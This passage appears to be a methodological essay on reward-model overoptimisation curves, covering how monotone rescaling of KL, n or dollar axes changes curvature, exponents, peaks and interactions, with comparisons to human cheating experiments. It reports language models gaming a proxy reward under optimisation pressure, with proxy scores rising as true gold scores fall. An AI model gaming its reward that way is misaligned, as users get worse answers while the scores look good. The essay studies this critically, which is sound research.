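with the minus sign before the peak and the plus sign after it. This b increases steadily with r, so it is a valid rescaling. In nats, some matching levels are:

| Gold score | KL on the best-of-n curve | KL on the reinforcement-learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0, at the start | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85, rising | 1.48 | 0.25 |
| 1, at the peak | 4 | 1 |
| 0.61, falling | 10.5 | 4 |
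| 0, falling | 16 | 7.39 |

(With these invented constants, reinforcement learning peaks at a lower KL. In the actual experiments it needed more KL than best-of-n.)

In general, the best-of-n curve peaks at a height of α²/(4β) and the reinforcement-learning curve at βe^(α/β − 1). Any two curves from these families with equal peak heights are rescalings of each other, so although each formula has two constants, the peak height is the only number that survives rescaling. For example, α = 2 and β = 1 in the best-of-n formula also give a peak of 1, and halving every d turns the first example into this curve. One caption in the paper by Gao and colleagues gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but this is the value of d at the peak, so it depends on the axis.

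Gao and colleagues also interpret the constants separately. They connect α with selection for luck, as in the model where the proxy is the goal plus noise, and β mainly with the reward model's failures on answers unlike its training data. This interpretation relies on using √KL as the axis, where α multiplies the straight part of the best-of-n formula and β the curved part. Against KL, the same formula is α√KL − βKL, so α multiplies the curved part and β the straight part. Splitting a curve this way therefore can't show how much each mechanism contributes unless there is a separate reason to use that axis, though both mechanisms may well be real.

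Even the unlimited fall in gold score is a property of the formulas, not the data. Suppose a prompt has finitely many possible answers and one has the highest proxy score. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns that answer, so the gold score levels off at that answer's gold score. The best-of-n formula must therefore fail at some n, though it held for n up to 60,000.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested the formulas on methods that learn directly from preference data, without a separate reward model. Instead of a gold score, they used how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a reference summary. The reinforcement-learning formula had half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL did about as well. The best-of-n formula is a quadratic in √KL, so these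 data barely distinguish between the two "laws" of Gao and colleagues. They distinguish a quadratic in KL from a quadratic in √KL only because KL was the agreed axis for all the points. If we don't know which axis x is measured on, the curve x − x²/4 could be a quadratic in either KL or √KL.

### Curvature on a slope and at a peak

The curvature of a gaming curve depends on how the pressure axis is scaled. People say that optimisation has diminishing returns when a rising curve is *concave*, meaning that its slope keeps decreasing, and that gaming accelerates when a rising curve is *convex*, meaning that its slope keeps increasing. The slope is the change in outcome per unit of pressure, so stretching the axis changes it.

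Against KL, written here as k, the best-of-n example is √k − k/4. Its second derivative is −1/(4k√k), which is negative everywhere, so returns diminish from the start. Against log KL, the second derivative becomes

(√k − k)/4,

which is positive below 1 nat and negative above it. Returns now seem to increase up to 1 nat and diminish only after that. (A logarithmic axis has no place for the starting model at zero nats, but this is not what causes the bend.) Someone who saw only the second plot might look for a change in the model's behaviour at 1 nat, although the choice of axis alone produced it.

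The chain rule shows what is going on. Write ψ for φ⁻¹, so that the relabelled curve is g(q) = f(ψ(q)). If everything is smooth, differentiating once gives g' = f'(ψ)ψ', and differentiating again gives

g'' = f''(ψ)ψ'² + f'(ψ)ψ''.

The first term has the same sign as the old curvature. The second term is the old slope times the curvature of the conversion, which can have either sign. In the example at 0.25 nats, f' = 0.75 and f'' = −2. For the logarithmic axis, ψ' and ψ'' both equal 0.25, so the terms are −0.125 and +0.1875. The second term is larger in magnitude, so the curvature changes from negative to positive.

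Rescaling the pressure axis can make the curvature positive, negative or zero at any point where the slope is not zero. If the conversion ψ has ψ' = 1 and ψ'' = c at that point, the new curvature is f'' + cf', whose sign depends on the choice of c. Using the curve's own height as the new pressure label straightens an entire rising stretch. Statements about diminishing returns or accelerating gaming therefore don't carry over from nats to dollars.

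At a smooth peak the slope is zero, so the second term vanishes and g'' = f''ψ'². Rescaling therefore keeps the sign of the curvature there but changes its size. At the example's peak, the second derivative is −1/32 against KL and −1/2 against √KL, so the peak looks much sharper against √KL. The same effect appears in the two formulas, where the second derivative against d is −1/2 at the best-of-n peak and −1 at the reinforcement-learning peak. The conversion between them has slope √2 at the peak, and squaring that slope gives the factor of 2 between the two second derivatives.

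The curvature at a peak keeps its sign only if the conversion is smooth there and has a non-zero slope. If ψ' is zero at the peak, g'' is zero too, and if ψ has a kink there, g'' may not exist. The peak survives in both cases, so it is safer to report that a peak exists than to report its curvature.

A similar problem arose in a debate about neural networks. Several studies had found that networks that do well on new data tend to sit at flat minima of the training loss, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) showed that relabelling the parameters can make a minimum much flatter or sharper while the network's predictions stay the same. The proof uses the many-variable version of the formula for g''. The paper also gives a one-dimensional example in which several minima have similar curvature until relabelling makes one much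 sharper or flatter than the others. So flatness cannot explain performance on new data unless someone justifies the choice of parameters. Likewise, a claim that models degrade "gently" after their peak while schools degrade "sharply" needs a common pressure axis.

### What happens to an exponent

A power law has the form y = cxᵃ, and its exponent a is often the main result that researchers report. If the new axis is z = xˢ, with s > 0, then x = z^(1/s) and

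y = cz^(a/s).

A suitable choice of s turns any positive exponent into any other. A gain proportional to √KL has an exponent of 1/2 against KL and 1 against d. Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps when reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, so the exponent against steps is also about 1. In best-of-n sampling, KL is close to log n for large n, so the gain grows roughly as √(log n), which isn't a power of n.

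Other changes of axis can turn a power law into a different kind of formula. On a logarithmic axis u = log x, the curve cxᵃ becomes ceᵃᵘ, an exponential. Adding a constant to the axis also breaks the power law, so whether a curve follows one depends on where zero is placed, and a bonus of zero need not mean zero pressure.

A disagreement over an exponent has affected how developers train language models. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of the computing budget. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, in a study known as Chinchilla, put the exponent at 0.50. If the computing budget grows tenfold, the best model is about 5.4 times as large under the first estimate and about 3.2 times as large under the second. Developers who followed the first estimate put more of their budgets into model size and less into training data.

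Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the difference to how the studies counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary and the positions of words, and Hoffmann and colleagues included them. If N is the count without embeddings, Pearce and Song estimate the total as

N + 47,491 × N^(1/3).

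This conversion is strictly increasing, so both counts put models in the same order. But the total is about twice N at ten million parameters and only about 5 per cent more than N at a billion, so the conversion stretches the small end of the scale differently from the large end. The two studies also counted computing power differently, since computation depends on the number of parameters.

Pearce and Song started from the Chinchilla law, excluded embeddings from the parameter count and restricted the models to the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used. The fitted exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78. When they trained five small models, they found an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters and 0.74 without embeddings. They also proved that the relationship without embeddings is not a true power law, so its fitted exponent depends on the range of sizes. If two ways of counting a model's parameters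 can produce such different exponents, there is little reason to expect one exponent to hold for both bonuses and KL.

### Where the peak is

A rescaling can move an interior peak to any position between the ends of the axis. In the best-of-n example, suppose the data run from 0 to 16 nats of KL. The peak is then halfway along the √KL axis and a quarter of the way along the KL axis. The n axis extends to about 24 million samples, so the peak, at n = 147, lies almost at its left edge. Readers might conclude from the √KL plot that performance declines only under heavy optimisation, and from the plot against n that it declines almost immediately.

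The formula that converts n into KL assumes that no two draws ever tie, and its derivation is short. Give each answer a rank u, the probability that a random answer from the starting model scores lower. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, the probability that the rank is below u is uⁿ, because all n draws must be below it. The best answer's rank therefore has density nuⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 for a single draw. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio:

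KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n,

since the average of log u for the best answer is −1/n.

But a language model can give the same answer more than once, and those draws tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the KL divergence. In their simplest example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the reward prefers one of them. As n grows, the system almost always returns the preferred answer, and the KL divergence approaches log 2, about 0.69 nats, without exceeding it. The formula gives about 3.2 nats at n = 64, and its value grows without limit.

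Beirami and colleagues also show that, with n samples, the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats if no answer has a probability above δ. With 64 samples and no answer more likely than one in a million, the bound is below 0.01 nats. With 60,000 samples, the bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if every answer is rarer than about one in 72 billion. That is plausible for long answers, but not for a prompt that most people would answer in two words.

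This correction does not undermine the successful prediction by Gao and colleagues. They calculated the KL divergence for best-of-n from the formula, so their best-of-n law is about n, and the true number of nats does not affect whether its prediction for n = 60,000 is correct. The correction can shift the best-of-n curve relative to a reinforcement-learning curve, whose KL comes from the trained model. In the two-answer example, the true KL still increases with every extra sample, so changing to the corrected axis is a monotone rescaling. It would move the peaks and alter the fitted constants, but it would not change the turning values.

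Converting a peak location between methods also needs care, because equal KL does not mean equal optimisation across methods. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning, in settings such as summarisation, typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall, and that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same KL. Best-of-n could still peak at a different number of samples.

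### What fitted formulas are still good for

A different axis would have given different formulas, but these scaling laws are still useful to a developer who uses one optimisation method and always measures it in the same way. Such a developer can use a formula that predicts the gold score at 10 nats from data below 6 nats, and can use the location of the peak to decide when to stop. Gao and colleagues found, for example, that language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL. Relabelling the axis would not make these predictions false, as long as the formula changed along with the labels.

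A later paper, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on M comparisons, with M from 600 to 300,000, and fitted the peak gold score with a + b√(log M). This formula accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation across proxy sizes, noise levels and optimisation methods. In one set-up, a straight line in M accounted for only 57 per cent and a formula with √M for 80, but one with log M did almost as well as √(log M). The data can therefore show that the peak score rises slowly with more comparisons, but they do not always identify the exact formula. The fits are comparable because M counts comparisons in every run.

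A real unit also makes it possible to add up amounts of pressure, which an ordinal scale does not. Gao and colleagues consider training in k rounds, with a new reward model for each round. Assume that each round covers a distance d/k, that these distances add up to d, and that α and β stay the same. The total gold score is then

d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is βd log k more than a single round would give. With α = β = 1 and d = e, one round ends with a gold score of 0, while two rounds end with about 1.88. This is a calculation and not an experimental result, and it may fail if any of the assumptions is wrong. But if all one knew was the order of the levels, one could not even say what half the distance was.

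The formulas are not informative when researchers apply them to a domain with an unrelated axis. Suppose a school system tests whether pupils' learning follows d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the teachers' bonus. The result would not show whether teachers and language models obey the same law, because the formula might fit on one reasonable axis and not on another.

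## How can two conditions be ranked when they may not share an axis?

What can be compared between two conditions depends on whether one monotone rescaling applies to both curves or each curve has its own. Suppose a school system offers teachers four sizes of bonus, once with a weak audit of exam results and once with a strong audit that takes up some teaching time. The true outcomes, all invented, are:

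| Bonus | Weak audit | Strong audit |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50 | 48 |
| $20 | 60 | 56 |
| $40 | 55 | 65 |
| $60 | 40 | 60 |

Dollars are a shared axis if $20 puts teachers under the same pressure with either audit. Any change of axis then relabels both curves the same way, so the two outcomes in each row stay paired. But a strong audit might change how much a bonus matters to teachers, for example by making them doubt that they can win it. Then $20 with one audit might match $35 with the other, and without a known conversion we can't tell which outcomes in the two columns to compare.

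### One rescaling for both conditions

With a single φ, each level p gets the new label φ(p) on both curves, and neither outcome changes. Several comparisons therefore survive:

- **Order and vertical gap at each level.** The weak audit leads by 4 points at $20 and trails by 10 at $40 on every axis.
- **Crossings, in order.** If the curves meet at p, they still meet at φ(p), and φ keeps several crossings in sequence.
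- **Which curve peaks first.** The best observed outcome comes at $20 with the weak audit and at $40 with the strong one, and φ keeps those levels in order.
- **The ratio of slopes at a matched level.** By the chain rule, a smooth relabelling multiplies both slopes there by the same factor, which cancels. If one more dollar adds 0.6 points of gaming with the weak audit and 0.2 with the strong one, the ratio is 3 on every such axis where the factor isn't zero.

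Monotone rescaling doesn't preserve distances along the axis or averages over it. "The strong audit delays the peak by $20" therefore applies only when the axis is in dollars. With straight lines between the data points, the strong audit leads by an average of 5 points from $0 to $60. If a rescaling stretches the first $20 over nine tenths of the axis, the weak audit leads by an average of 1.8 points.

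The reward models of different sizes in the experiment by Gao and colleagues come close to having a shared axis. In best-of-n sampling, 100 draws are 100 draws whichever reward model picks the winner, and one formula converts n into KL for every size. (Ties can break this. If a model gives one answer 99 per cent of the time, a reward model that prefers the common answer can never push the true KL above about 0.01 nats, while one that prefers the rare answer can push it to 4.6. The number of draws is still shared.)

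Larger reward models gave better gold scores overall. In the reinforcement-learning fits, d(α − β log d), α was the same for every size and β fell as the reward model grew. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a smaller β means a later and higher peak. With α = 1, the peak is at d² ≈ 7.4 nats with a height of 1.36 when β is 0.5, and at d² ≈ 20 nats with a height of 1.79 when β is 0.4. Any shared rescaling keeps these peaks in the same order but can change the 13-nat distance between them.

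The same formulas imply that the curves for all sizes cross at 1 nat, because log d is zero there and only α is left. Below 1 nat, the smaller reward model's curve would be higher. A crossing survives monotone rescaling, but this one comes from a formula that Gao and colleagues doubt at low KL, so only measured scores can show whether it exists.

How two conditions compare can also depend on which of two sensible axes is used. The language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL, but the larger one had moved less far in KL after the same number of training steps, so it should take more steps to reach its peak. Within each run, steps and KL put the pressure levels in the same order, but the conversion from steps to KL differs between models, so changing axes applies a different φ to each curve. A developer deciding how long to train needs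 the step axis, while someone asking how far a model can safely move from its starting point needs KL.

### A separate rescaling for each condition

When each condition has its own φ, the two curves no longer share pressure levels at which they can be compared, so the gap between them, their crossings, the order in which they peak and the ratio of their slopes are not preserved. Each curve's sequence of start, turning and end values is preserved. In the audit example, both curves still have an interior peak, the strong audit's peak is still 5 points higher, and only the weak audit's curve ends below its start.

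Reinforcement learning and best-of-n are a real example of two conditions that may not share an axis. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement or damage, so it looks slower and gentler on a KL plot. Gao and colleagues advise against reading the plot that way and attribute the difference in KL to how each method searches.

Best-of-n only chooses among answers the starting model already gives, so it stays close to that model. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the model from the previous step, and the changes build up, including any that affect neither score.

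Peak heights can be compared without using KL. Both methods start from the same model, whose average gold score is set to zero, and Gao and colleagues report that reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak. That result holds however each method's axis is rescaled. It may still depend on the training settings, since Gao and colleagues mostly used the defaults for their reinforcement-learning algorithm.

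### Comparing rankings between domains

Schools and language models have no shared axis, but a researcher can rank the conditions within each domain and then compare the rankings. For the claim that the true outcome peaks later when the proxy is harder to game, the conditions could be three audits in schools, where the axis is the bonus, and three sizes of reward model in language models, where the axis is KL.

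Suppose the true outcome peaks at $20, $30 and $80 as the audits get stronger, and at 4, 9 and 10 nats as the reward models get larger. The rankings agree, because the peak moves to higher pressure in both cases. They would still agree if we rescaled dollars by any φ and nats by a different one, since ranking the peaks doesn't require comparing dollars with nats. The larger gap comes last in the schools and first in the models, but rescaling either axis could change which of its gaps is larger.

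The researcher has to decide beforehand which conditions correspond, since the curves don't show that a strong audit is the counterpart of a large reward model. Chance agreement also becomes less likely with more conditions. If all orders are equally likely, two rankings agree by chance half the time with two conditions, one time in six with three, and one time in 24 with four.

If two curves cross, with one higher at low pressure and the other at high pressure, the better condition depends on the pressure level, and "moderate pressure" in schools has no counterpart in models. The conditions can still be ranked by which curve peaks at a lower pressure. If even the conditions within one domain lack a shared axis, the researcher can rank them by peak height or final value instead.

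### Interactions that a new outcome scale removes

Many claims about conditions go further than a ranking. "A strong audit makes gaming less sensitive to the bonus" is a claim about an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Suppose inspectors find these numbers of cheating cases per 1,000 classrooms:

| | Small bonus | Large bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Weak audit | 10 | 40 |
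| Strong audit | 5 | 20 |

The larger bonus adds 30 cases with the weak audit and 15 with the strong one, so the strong audit seems to halve the effect. But cheating quadruples in both rows, so there is no interaction on a logarithmic scale. The number of classrooms per case of cheating falls from 100 to 25 with the weak audit and from 200 to 50 with the strong one, so on this scale the bonus seems to have twice the effect with the strong audit. All three scales put the four cells in the same order of severity.

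The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus made this problem well known among memory researchers. In *On interpretation of interactions* (1978), he imagined an experiment in which people in one condition seem to forget faster than people in another, judging by how often they answer correctly after 5 and 20 seconds. Psychologists use the percentage of correct answers as a measure of the quality of the stored memory, but they rarely know how one converts into the other. Loftus drew four possible conversions, all increasing. Two kept the difference in forgetting, one removed it and one reversed it.

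Only a *crossover* interaction, in which the order of the conditions along one factor depends on the level of the other, is sure to survive. Suppose cheating rises from 10 to 40 with one audit and from 20 to 30 with another. For any increasing scale ψ, the interval from ψ(10) to ψ(40) contains the interval from ψ(20) to ψ(30), so the first rise is always larger.

A two-by-two interaction without a crossover can always be removed. If the four values are all different, the lowest and highest are in opposite corners of the table, and replacing the values, from lowest to highest, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 removes the interaction. In the table above, the strong audit's row becomes 0 and 2 and the weak audit's row becomes 1 and 3, so both rise by 2. This works however large the interaction is, because the replacement depends only on the order of the original values.

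Studies with more levels can say more. Suppose that on some scale each result is just a row effect plus a column effect, with rows p, q and r and columns a, b and c. If r + b exceeds q + c, and q + a exceeds p + b, then adding the two inequalities and cancelling b and q shows that r + a must exceed p + c. Loftus gives a table of proportions that breaks this rule:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
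| r | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| p | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Here 0.70 exceeds 0.65 and 0.45 exceeds 0.35, but 0.50 does not exceed 0.55. No increasing scale removes this interaction, even though all the rows have the same order and all the columns have the same order. A study of three audits and three bonuses could therefore find a scale-free interaction that a study of two of each would miss.

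Psychologists have been slow to recognise that rescaling can remove some interactions. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, checked 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks and found no mention of it. They showed invented results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, and only four recognised that the interaction was removable. They also collected 66 significant two-by-two interactions from the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, of which only four clearly crossed over. Many of the rest were borderline cases, where one factor seems to have no effect at one level of the other. These survive rescaling only if the effect is exactly zero, which a non-significant test cannot establish. The interactions came from one journal and the people mainly from one department, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

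Rescaling pressure affects interactions differently from rescaling the outcome. A shared rescaling of the bonus moves the two columns of the cheating table closer together or further apart but doesn't change any of the four numbers, so the comparison of 30 against 15 stays the same. If each condition is rescaled separately, even a crossover is lost, because the large bonus with one audit may match the small bonus with the other, or no bonus in the study. The table below compares these cases with a change of outcome scale that applies to both conditions while they share a pressure axis.

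| Comparison | Shared rescaling of pressure | Separate rescalings of pressure | Rescaling of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which curve is higher at a level | survives | lost | survives |
| Order of crossings | survives | lost | survives |
| Which curve peaks first | survives | lost | survives |
| Size of the gap at a level | survives | lost | lost |
| Ratio of slopes at a level | survives | lost | survives only where the curves meet |
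| Which peak is higher | survives | survives | survives |
| Difference in peak height | survives | survives | lost |

### Taking pressure off the plot

An *outcome trace* plots the true outcome against the proxy score at each level of pressure and joins the points in order of pressure. Relabelling the levels changes neither the outcome nor the score, so the trace is the same under every monotone rescaling of pressure. Two conditions with unrelated pressure axes can therefore appear on one plot, as long as they share a proxy and a measure of the true outcome.

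Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as n grows:

| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a muddled passage about mussels | −0.192 | −0.523 |
| 3 | a pipe | 0.032 | −0.017 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.234 | 0.483 |
| 30 | something for stirring liquid | 0.653 | −0.154 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.897 | −0.337 |
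| 3,000 and 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.900 | 0.273 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.953 | 0.549 |

The last two columns are the outcome trace. The tornado won at n = 100, 300 and 1,000, but it is only one point on the trace. The gold score rises, falls, then rises again to its highest value, which belongs to the pothole, not the sponge. Traces for single questions are often this erratic, and the clean rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

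When Gao and colleagues plotted average gold scores against average proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike than they had on the KL axis, but they still differed. At equal proxy scores, best-of-n had the higher gold score early on, while reinforcement learning later reached a higher peak. The claim that reinforcement learning is slower depended on KL, so it does not carry over to this plot.

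If the proxy score rises strictly with pressure, an outcome trace is an ordinary gaming curve with the proxy score as its pressure axis. The choice of axis still affects how conditions compare, as another result from the same experiment shows. Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty of varying strength to reinforcement learning. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. On a KL axis, the penalty therefore looks harmless and has the same effect as stopping early. On an outcome trace, it looks harmful because the model has a higher proxy score for the same gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings, but even with more data, the choice between the two plots would depend on whether equal pressure means equal KL or equal proxy score.

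The trace is not always the better plot either. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n can share a reward model, and therefore a proxy scale, but they use KL differently. Reward models of different sizes can share a KL axis, but each produces scores on its own scale, so Gao and colleagues had to recentre and rescale the scores before comparing them.

### Testing whether the conditions differ only in pressure

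Two gaming curves with the same list of turning values always match under some rescaling, so such a match shows little. Matching two outcomes at once is much harder. Suppose the proxy score rises strictly with pressure in both methods, and at a proxy score of 1 one method has a gold score of 0.8 and the other has 0.5. Any conversion that matches the proxy scores must pair the pressure levels where each method's proxy score is 1, and the gold scores differ there. One conversion can match both outcomes if and only if the two traces of gold score against proxy score coincide, in which case it pairs the levels with equal proxy scores.

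Psychologists have used this idea since 1979, when Donald Bamber introduced *state-trace analysis*. The method tests whether several experimental factors act on two measured outcomes through a single hidden variable, such as the strength of a memory. If the outcomes are functions g₁(θ) and g₂(θ) of one hidden variable θ, then plotting one against the other puts all the points on a single curve, whichever factors produced them. If the points fill an area or lie on two different curves, more than one hidden variable is changing. Dunn and Kalish (2018) wrote a book on the method.

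An experiment yields only a few points, and some curve will pass through any such set. Most users therefore also assume that both outcomes rise with the hidden variable. The points must then lie on a rising curve, so the experimental conditions have the same order on both outcomes.

Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, applied this test to studies that other researchers had cited as evidence for two separate kinds of mental process. In one study, people judged whether arguments were valid, with or without time pressure. Time pressure strengthened the effect of believable conclusions and weakened the effect of actual validity, which seemed to show a fast process and a slow one. But when Stephens and colleagues plotted acceptance rates for the four types of argument with time pressure against the rates without it, the points fell very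 close to a single rising curve. They found the same for many of the effects in 37 papers on reasoning and category learning.

The psychologist Gregory Ashby argues in *Is State-Trace Analysis an Appropriate Tool* (2014) that the method was designed to find data consistent with variation in one parameter, not to count mental systems. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, add that the assumption that performance rises steadily with the parameter is unnecessary and often false. Their example is a model of how people sort objects that vary in two features. As attention shifts towards one feature, performance improves steadily on a task where only that feature matters. On a task where both features matter equally, performance improves until attention is evenly split and then gets worse. The trace therefore rises and then falls, even though only one parameter varies.

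The gold score and the proxy score can behave this way as pressure grows. A test that requires a rising trace would count every fall in the gold score as evidence of a second hidden variable, even if only pressure changed. For gaming experiments, it is better to assume only that the proxy score rises with pressure. Then, if two conditions have clearly different gold scores at the same proxy score, they must differ in something besides pressure.

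Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, had already answered Ashby's first criticism. They agree that the method cannot count systems, partly because nobody has defined a "system" well enough to count. But they defend the assumption of steady rises as modest, since a measure that falls while the thing it measures rises is a poor measure. If an outcome peaks, they suggest finding a better measure, or assuming a single peak and collecting more points. Finding a better measure makes sense when the outcome matters only as a measure of memory. It doesn't help with gaming, where researchers want to study the fall in the true outcome.

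Both sides accept limits on what a trace can show. A single curve also appears if the two outcomes carry the same information. Dunn and colleagues give the example of two scores for a detection task, one calculated from the other by a fixed formula. If a school's "independent" test were the rewarded exam marked on a different scale, its trace would be one curve under every audit. Two apparent curves can also mislead, because a study may have missed the points that join them. This can happen even when a single hidden variable drives both outcomes, if neither outcome rises steadily with it.

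By this test, reinforcement learning and best-of-n differ in more than how much pressure they apply. Their traces separate early and peak at different heights, so unless noise accounts for the difference, no conversion between n and the KL of reinforcement learning can match both the proxy and the gold scores. The two methods could still share a pressure axis. Two audits can share the dollar axis and have different traces, because an audit changes what teachers do at a given pressure. The methods could also produce the same kind of gaming. Yeates and colleagues (2014), in *State-trace analysis*, argue from computer simulations that separate curves can come from changing one parameter of a single learning system.

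### The units of the trace

Removing pressure from the plot leaves two other scales whose units matter. This is often manageable within one experiment. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n use the same proxy, so any increasing rescaling of the proxy changes the horizontal axis in the same way for both curves and preserves their crossings and the order of their peaks.

No such agreement exists between schools and language models. A school's trace might plot an unrewarded test against the rewarded exam, while a model's trace plots one reward model's score against another's. Nobody knows how many exam points equal one point of reward, so the proxy score is another horizontal axis with an unknown conversion, and each trace can be rescaled separately, just as the original curves could. If the proxy scores rise throughout, only the list of start, turning and end values of the true outcome survives,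 and the original curves already gave that list.

Expressing both proxies and both true outcomes in standard deviations does not solve this, because the spread among pupils depends on who is in the schools, and the spread among a model's answers depends on the prompts and the starting model. If researchers drew their pupils from a wider range of schools, and teachers did nothing differently, the same gain in marks would equal fewer standard deviations. The slope of the trace, such as half a standard deviation of learning per standard deviation of exam gain, would also change unless the spread on both tests grew in the same proportion.

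## Does gaming by people rise with the size of the incentive?

In many experiments, people cheat about as much for a large sum as for a small one, but in some, cheating rises steeply with the sum, and in a few it falls. Most of the evidence comes from games in which people roll a die in private and are paid according to what they report. Researchers usually cannot tell who lied, so they measure lying across the group by how much more often people report a winning roll than they would if everyone were honest.

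In these games, the report is the proxy and the roll is the true outcome. Nobody can roll better by trying harder, so the true outcome is the same on average at every stake. The games can therefore show how the amount of gaming changes with the stake, but not whether a true outcome peaks as incentives grow.

### Four games at four stakes

In *Incentives and cheating*, Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) ran four games with 1,200 participants in a laboratory at the University of California San Diego. Each participant played one game for one stake ($1, $5, $20 or $50), which made 16 groups of 75.

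In the basic die game, participants rolled a six-sided die in private and wrote down the number. They earned the stake if they wrote down a 5 and nothing otherwise. A second version began with 15 minutes of unpaid typing, because the researchers expected people who felt badly treated to cheat more. In the "mind game", participants first thought of a number from one to six, then rolled the die and reported whether the two matched. The fourth game was a mind game with a second player, who received the stake if the first player reported no match and nothing otherwise.

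An honest group would win one time in six, or 16.7 per cent, in all four games. The groups reported these shares of wins:

| Game | $1 | $5 | $20 | $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die game | 25% | 29% | 33% | 23% |
| Die game after unpaid typing | 32% | 32% | 32% | 29% |
| Mind game | 32% | 47% | 41% | 49% |
| Mind game with a second player | 28% | 29% | 49% | 49% |

Some of these wins were real. If a share L of the losers claim to have won, the share of reported wins is 1/6 + (5/6)L. A reported rate of 23 per cent therefore means that about 8 per cent of the losers lied, and a rate of 49 per cent means that about 39 per cent did. L rises with the reported rate, so the conversion doesn't affect the direction of any row or the ranking of the games.

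In both die games people reported slightly fewer wins at $50 than at $1, and Kajackaite and Gneezy found no significant trend in either. In both mind games the rate rose with the stake, and there the trend was significant. The basic mind game dips at $20, but only by about four people out of 75. With the two mind games combined, the rates are roughly 30, 38, 45 and 49 per cent, which is a rise at every step. (Kajackaite and Gneezy combined them because the second player made no significant difference overall, although at $5 the gap between 47 and 29 per cent was significant.)

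The basic mind game also had a higher rate than the basic die game at every stake. Relabelling the stakes in the same way for both games doesn't change that ranking. The other two games swap ranks between $5 and $20, but the gaps at the low stakes amount to two or three people, so the swap may well be due to chance.

The table supports conclusions only about direction and ranking. In the basic mind game, the rate rises 15 points between $1 and $5 and only two more by $50, which looks like sharply diminishing returns. In the version with a second player, it barely rises up to $5 and then rises 20 points by $20, which looks like a threshold. But both patterns depend on how the stakes are spaced on the axis, and chance typically moves a rate based on 75 people by five or six points.

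### When more money also means more fear

Kajackaite and Gneezy attribute the difference between the games to fear of exposure. A participant in the die game may wonder whether the roll is private, and may worry more about it when the researchers offer $50. In the mind game, even a hidden camera couldn't reveal a lie, because only the participant knows which number he or she had in mind.

In their model, a person facing a stake of s dollars lies when

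s − C − γF(s, p) > 0.

C is the person's intrinsic cost of lying, which is very large for someone who would never lie and zero for someone who doesn't mind lying. F is the fear of exposure, which grows with the stake and with p, the person's perceived probability of exposure. The parameter γ is how strongly the person feels that fear. Kajackaite and Gneezy assume that each extra dollar adds more fear than the one before.

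Suppose, to take invented numbers, that in the die game everyone's fear is worth s²/40 dollars, and that in the mind game there is no fear at all. The stake minus the fear, which we can call the net temptation, is then:

| Stake | Net temptation, die game | Net temptation, mind game |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| $5 | 4.38 | 5 |
| $20 | 10 | 20 |
| $50 | −12.50 | 50 |

People lie when the net temptation exceeds their aversion to lying. Lying rises with the stake throughout the mind game, but in the die game it rises only until the stake reaches $20, then falls to zero by $50.

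In this example, net temptation rises with the stake up to $20 and then falls, so a stake of $39 creates the same net temptation as a stake of $1, and $50 creates less than either. This contradicts the assumption in earlier sections that a bigger bonus always means more pressure. Converting dollars to net temptation is therefore not a monotone rescaling, and the features that survive monotone rescaling need not survive it. For example, lying has an interior peak on the dollar axis but rises steadily with net temptation.

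Both curves would be correct. An employer who sets bonuses needs the curve plotted against dollars, because the employer controls dollars. Someone who wants to know whether people game more when they are pushed harder needs the other curve, which requires the researcher to show that larger sums pushed people harder.

The evidence for the fear explanation is indirect, since Kajackaite and Gneezy did not measure fear. Averaged over the four stakes, people reported about 15 percentage points more wins in the basic mind game than in the basic die game, but this may also be because they could more easily convince themselves that they had the right number in mind. Kajackaite and Gneezy reply that self-deception would not explain why lying rises with the stake. They also found that men reported significantly more wins than women in the die games but not in the mind games, and suggest that the risk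 of exposure deterred women more. But the estimated gaps were not very different, at about 10 points in the die games and 6 in the mind games.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) provides better support. In one of its experiments, a computer made the random draw, and participants inflated their reports significantly less when the researchers could see the true result. The procedure was meant to remove worries about practical consequences, such as exclusion from future experiments, so participants apparently cared about looking honest even when nothing would happen to them.

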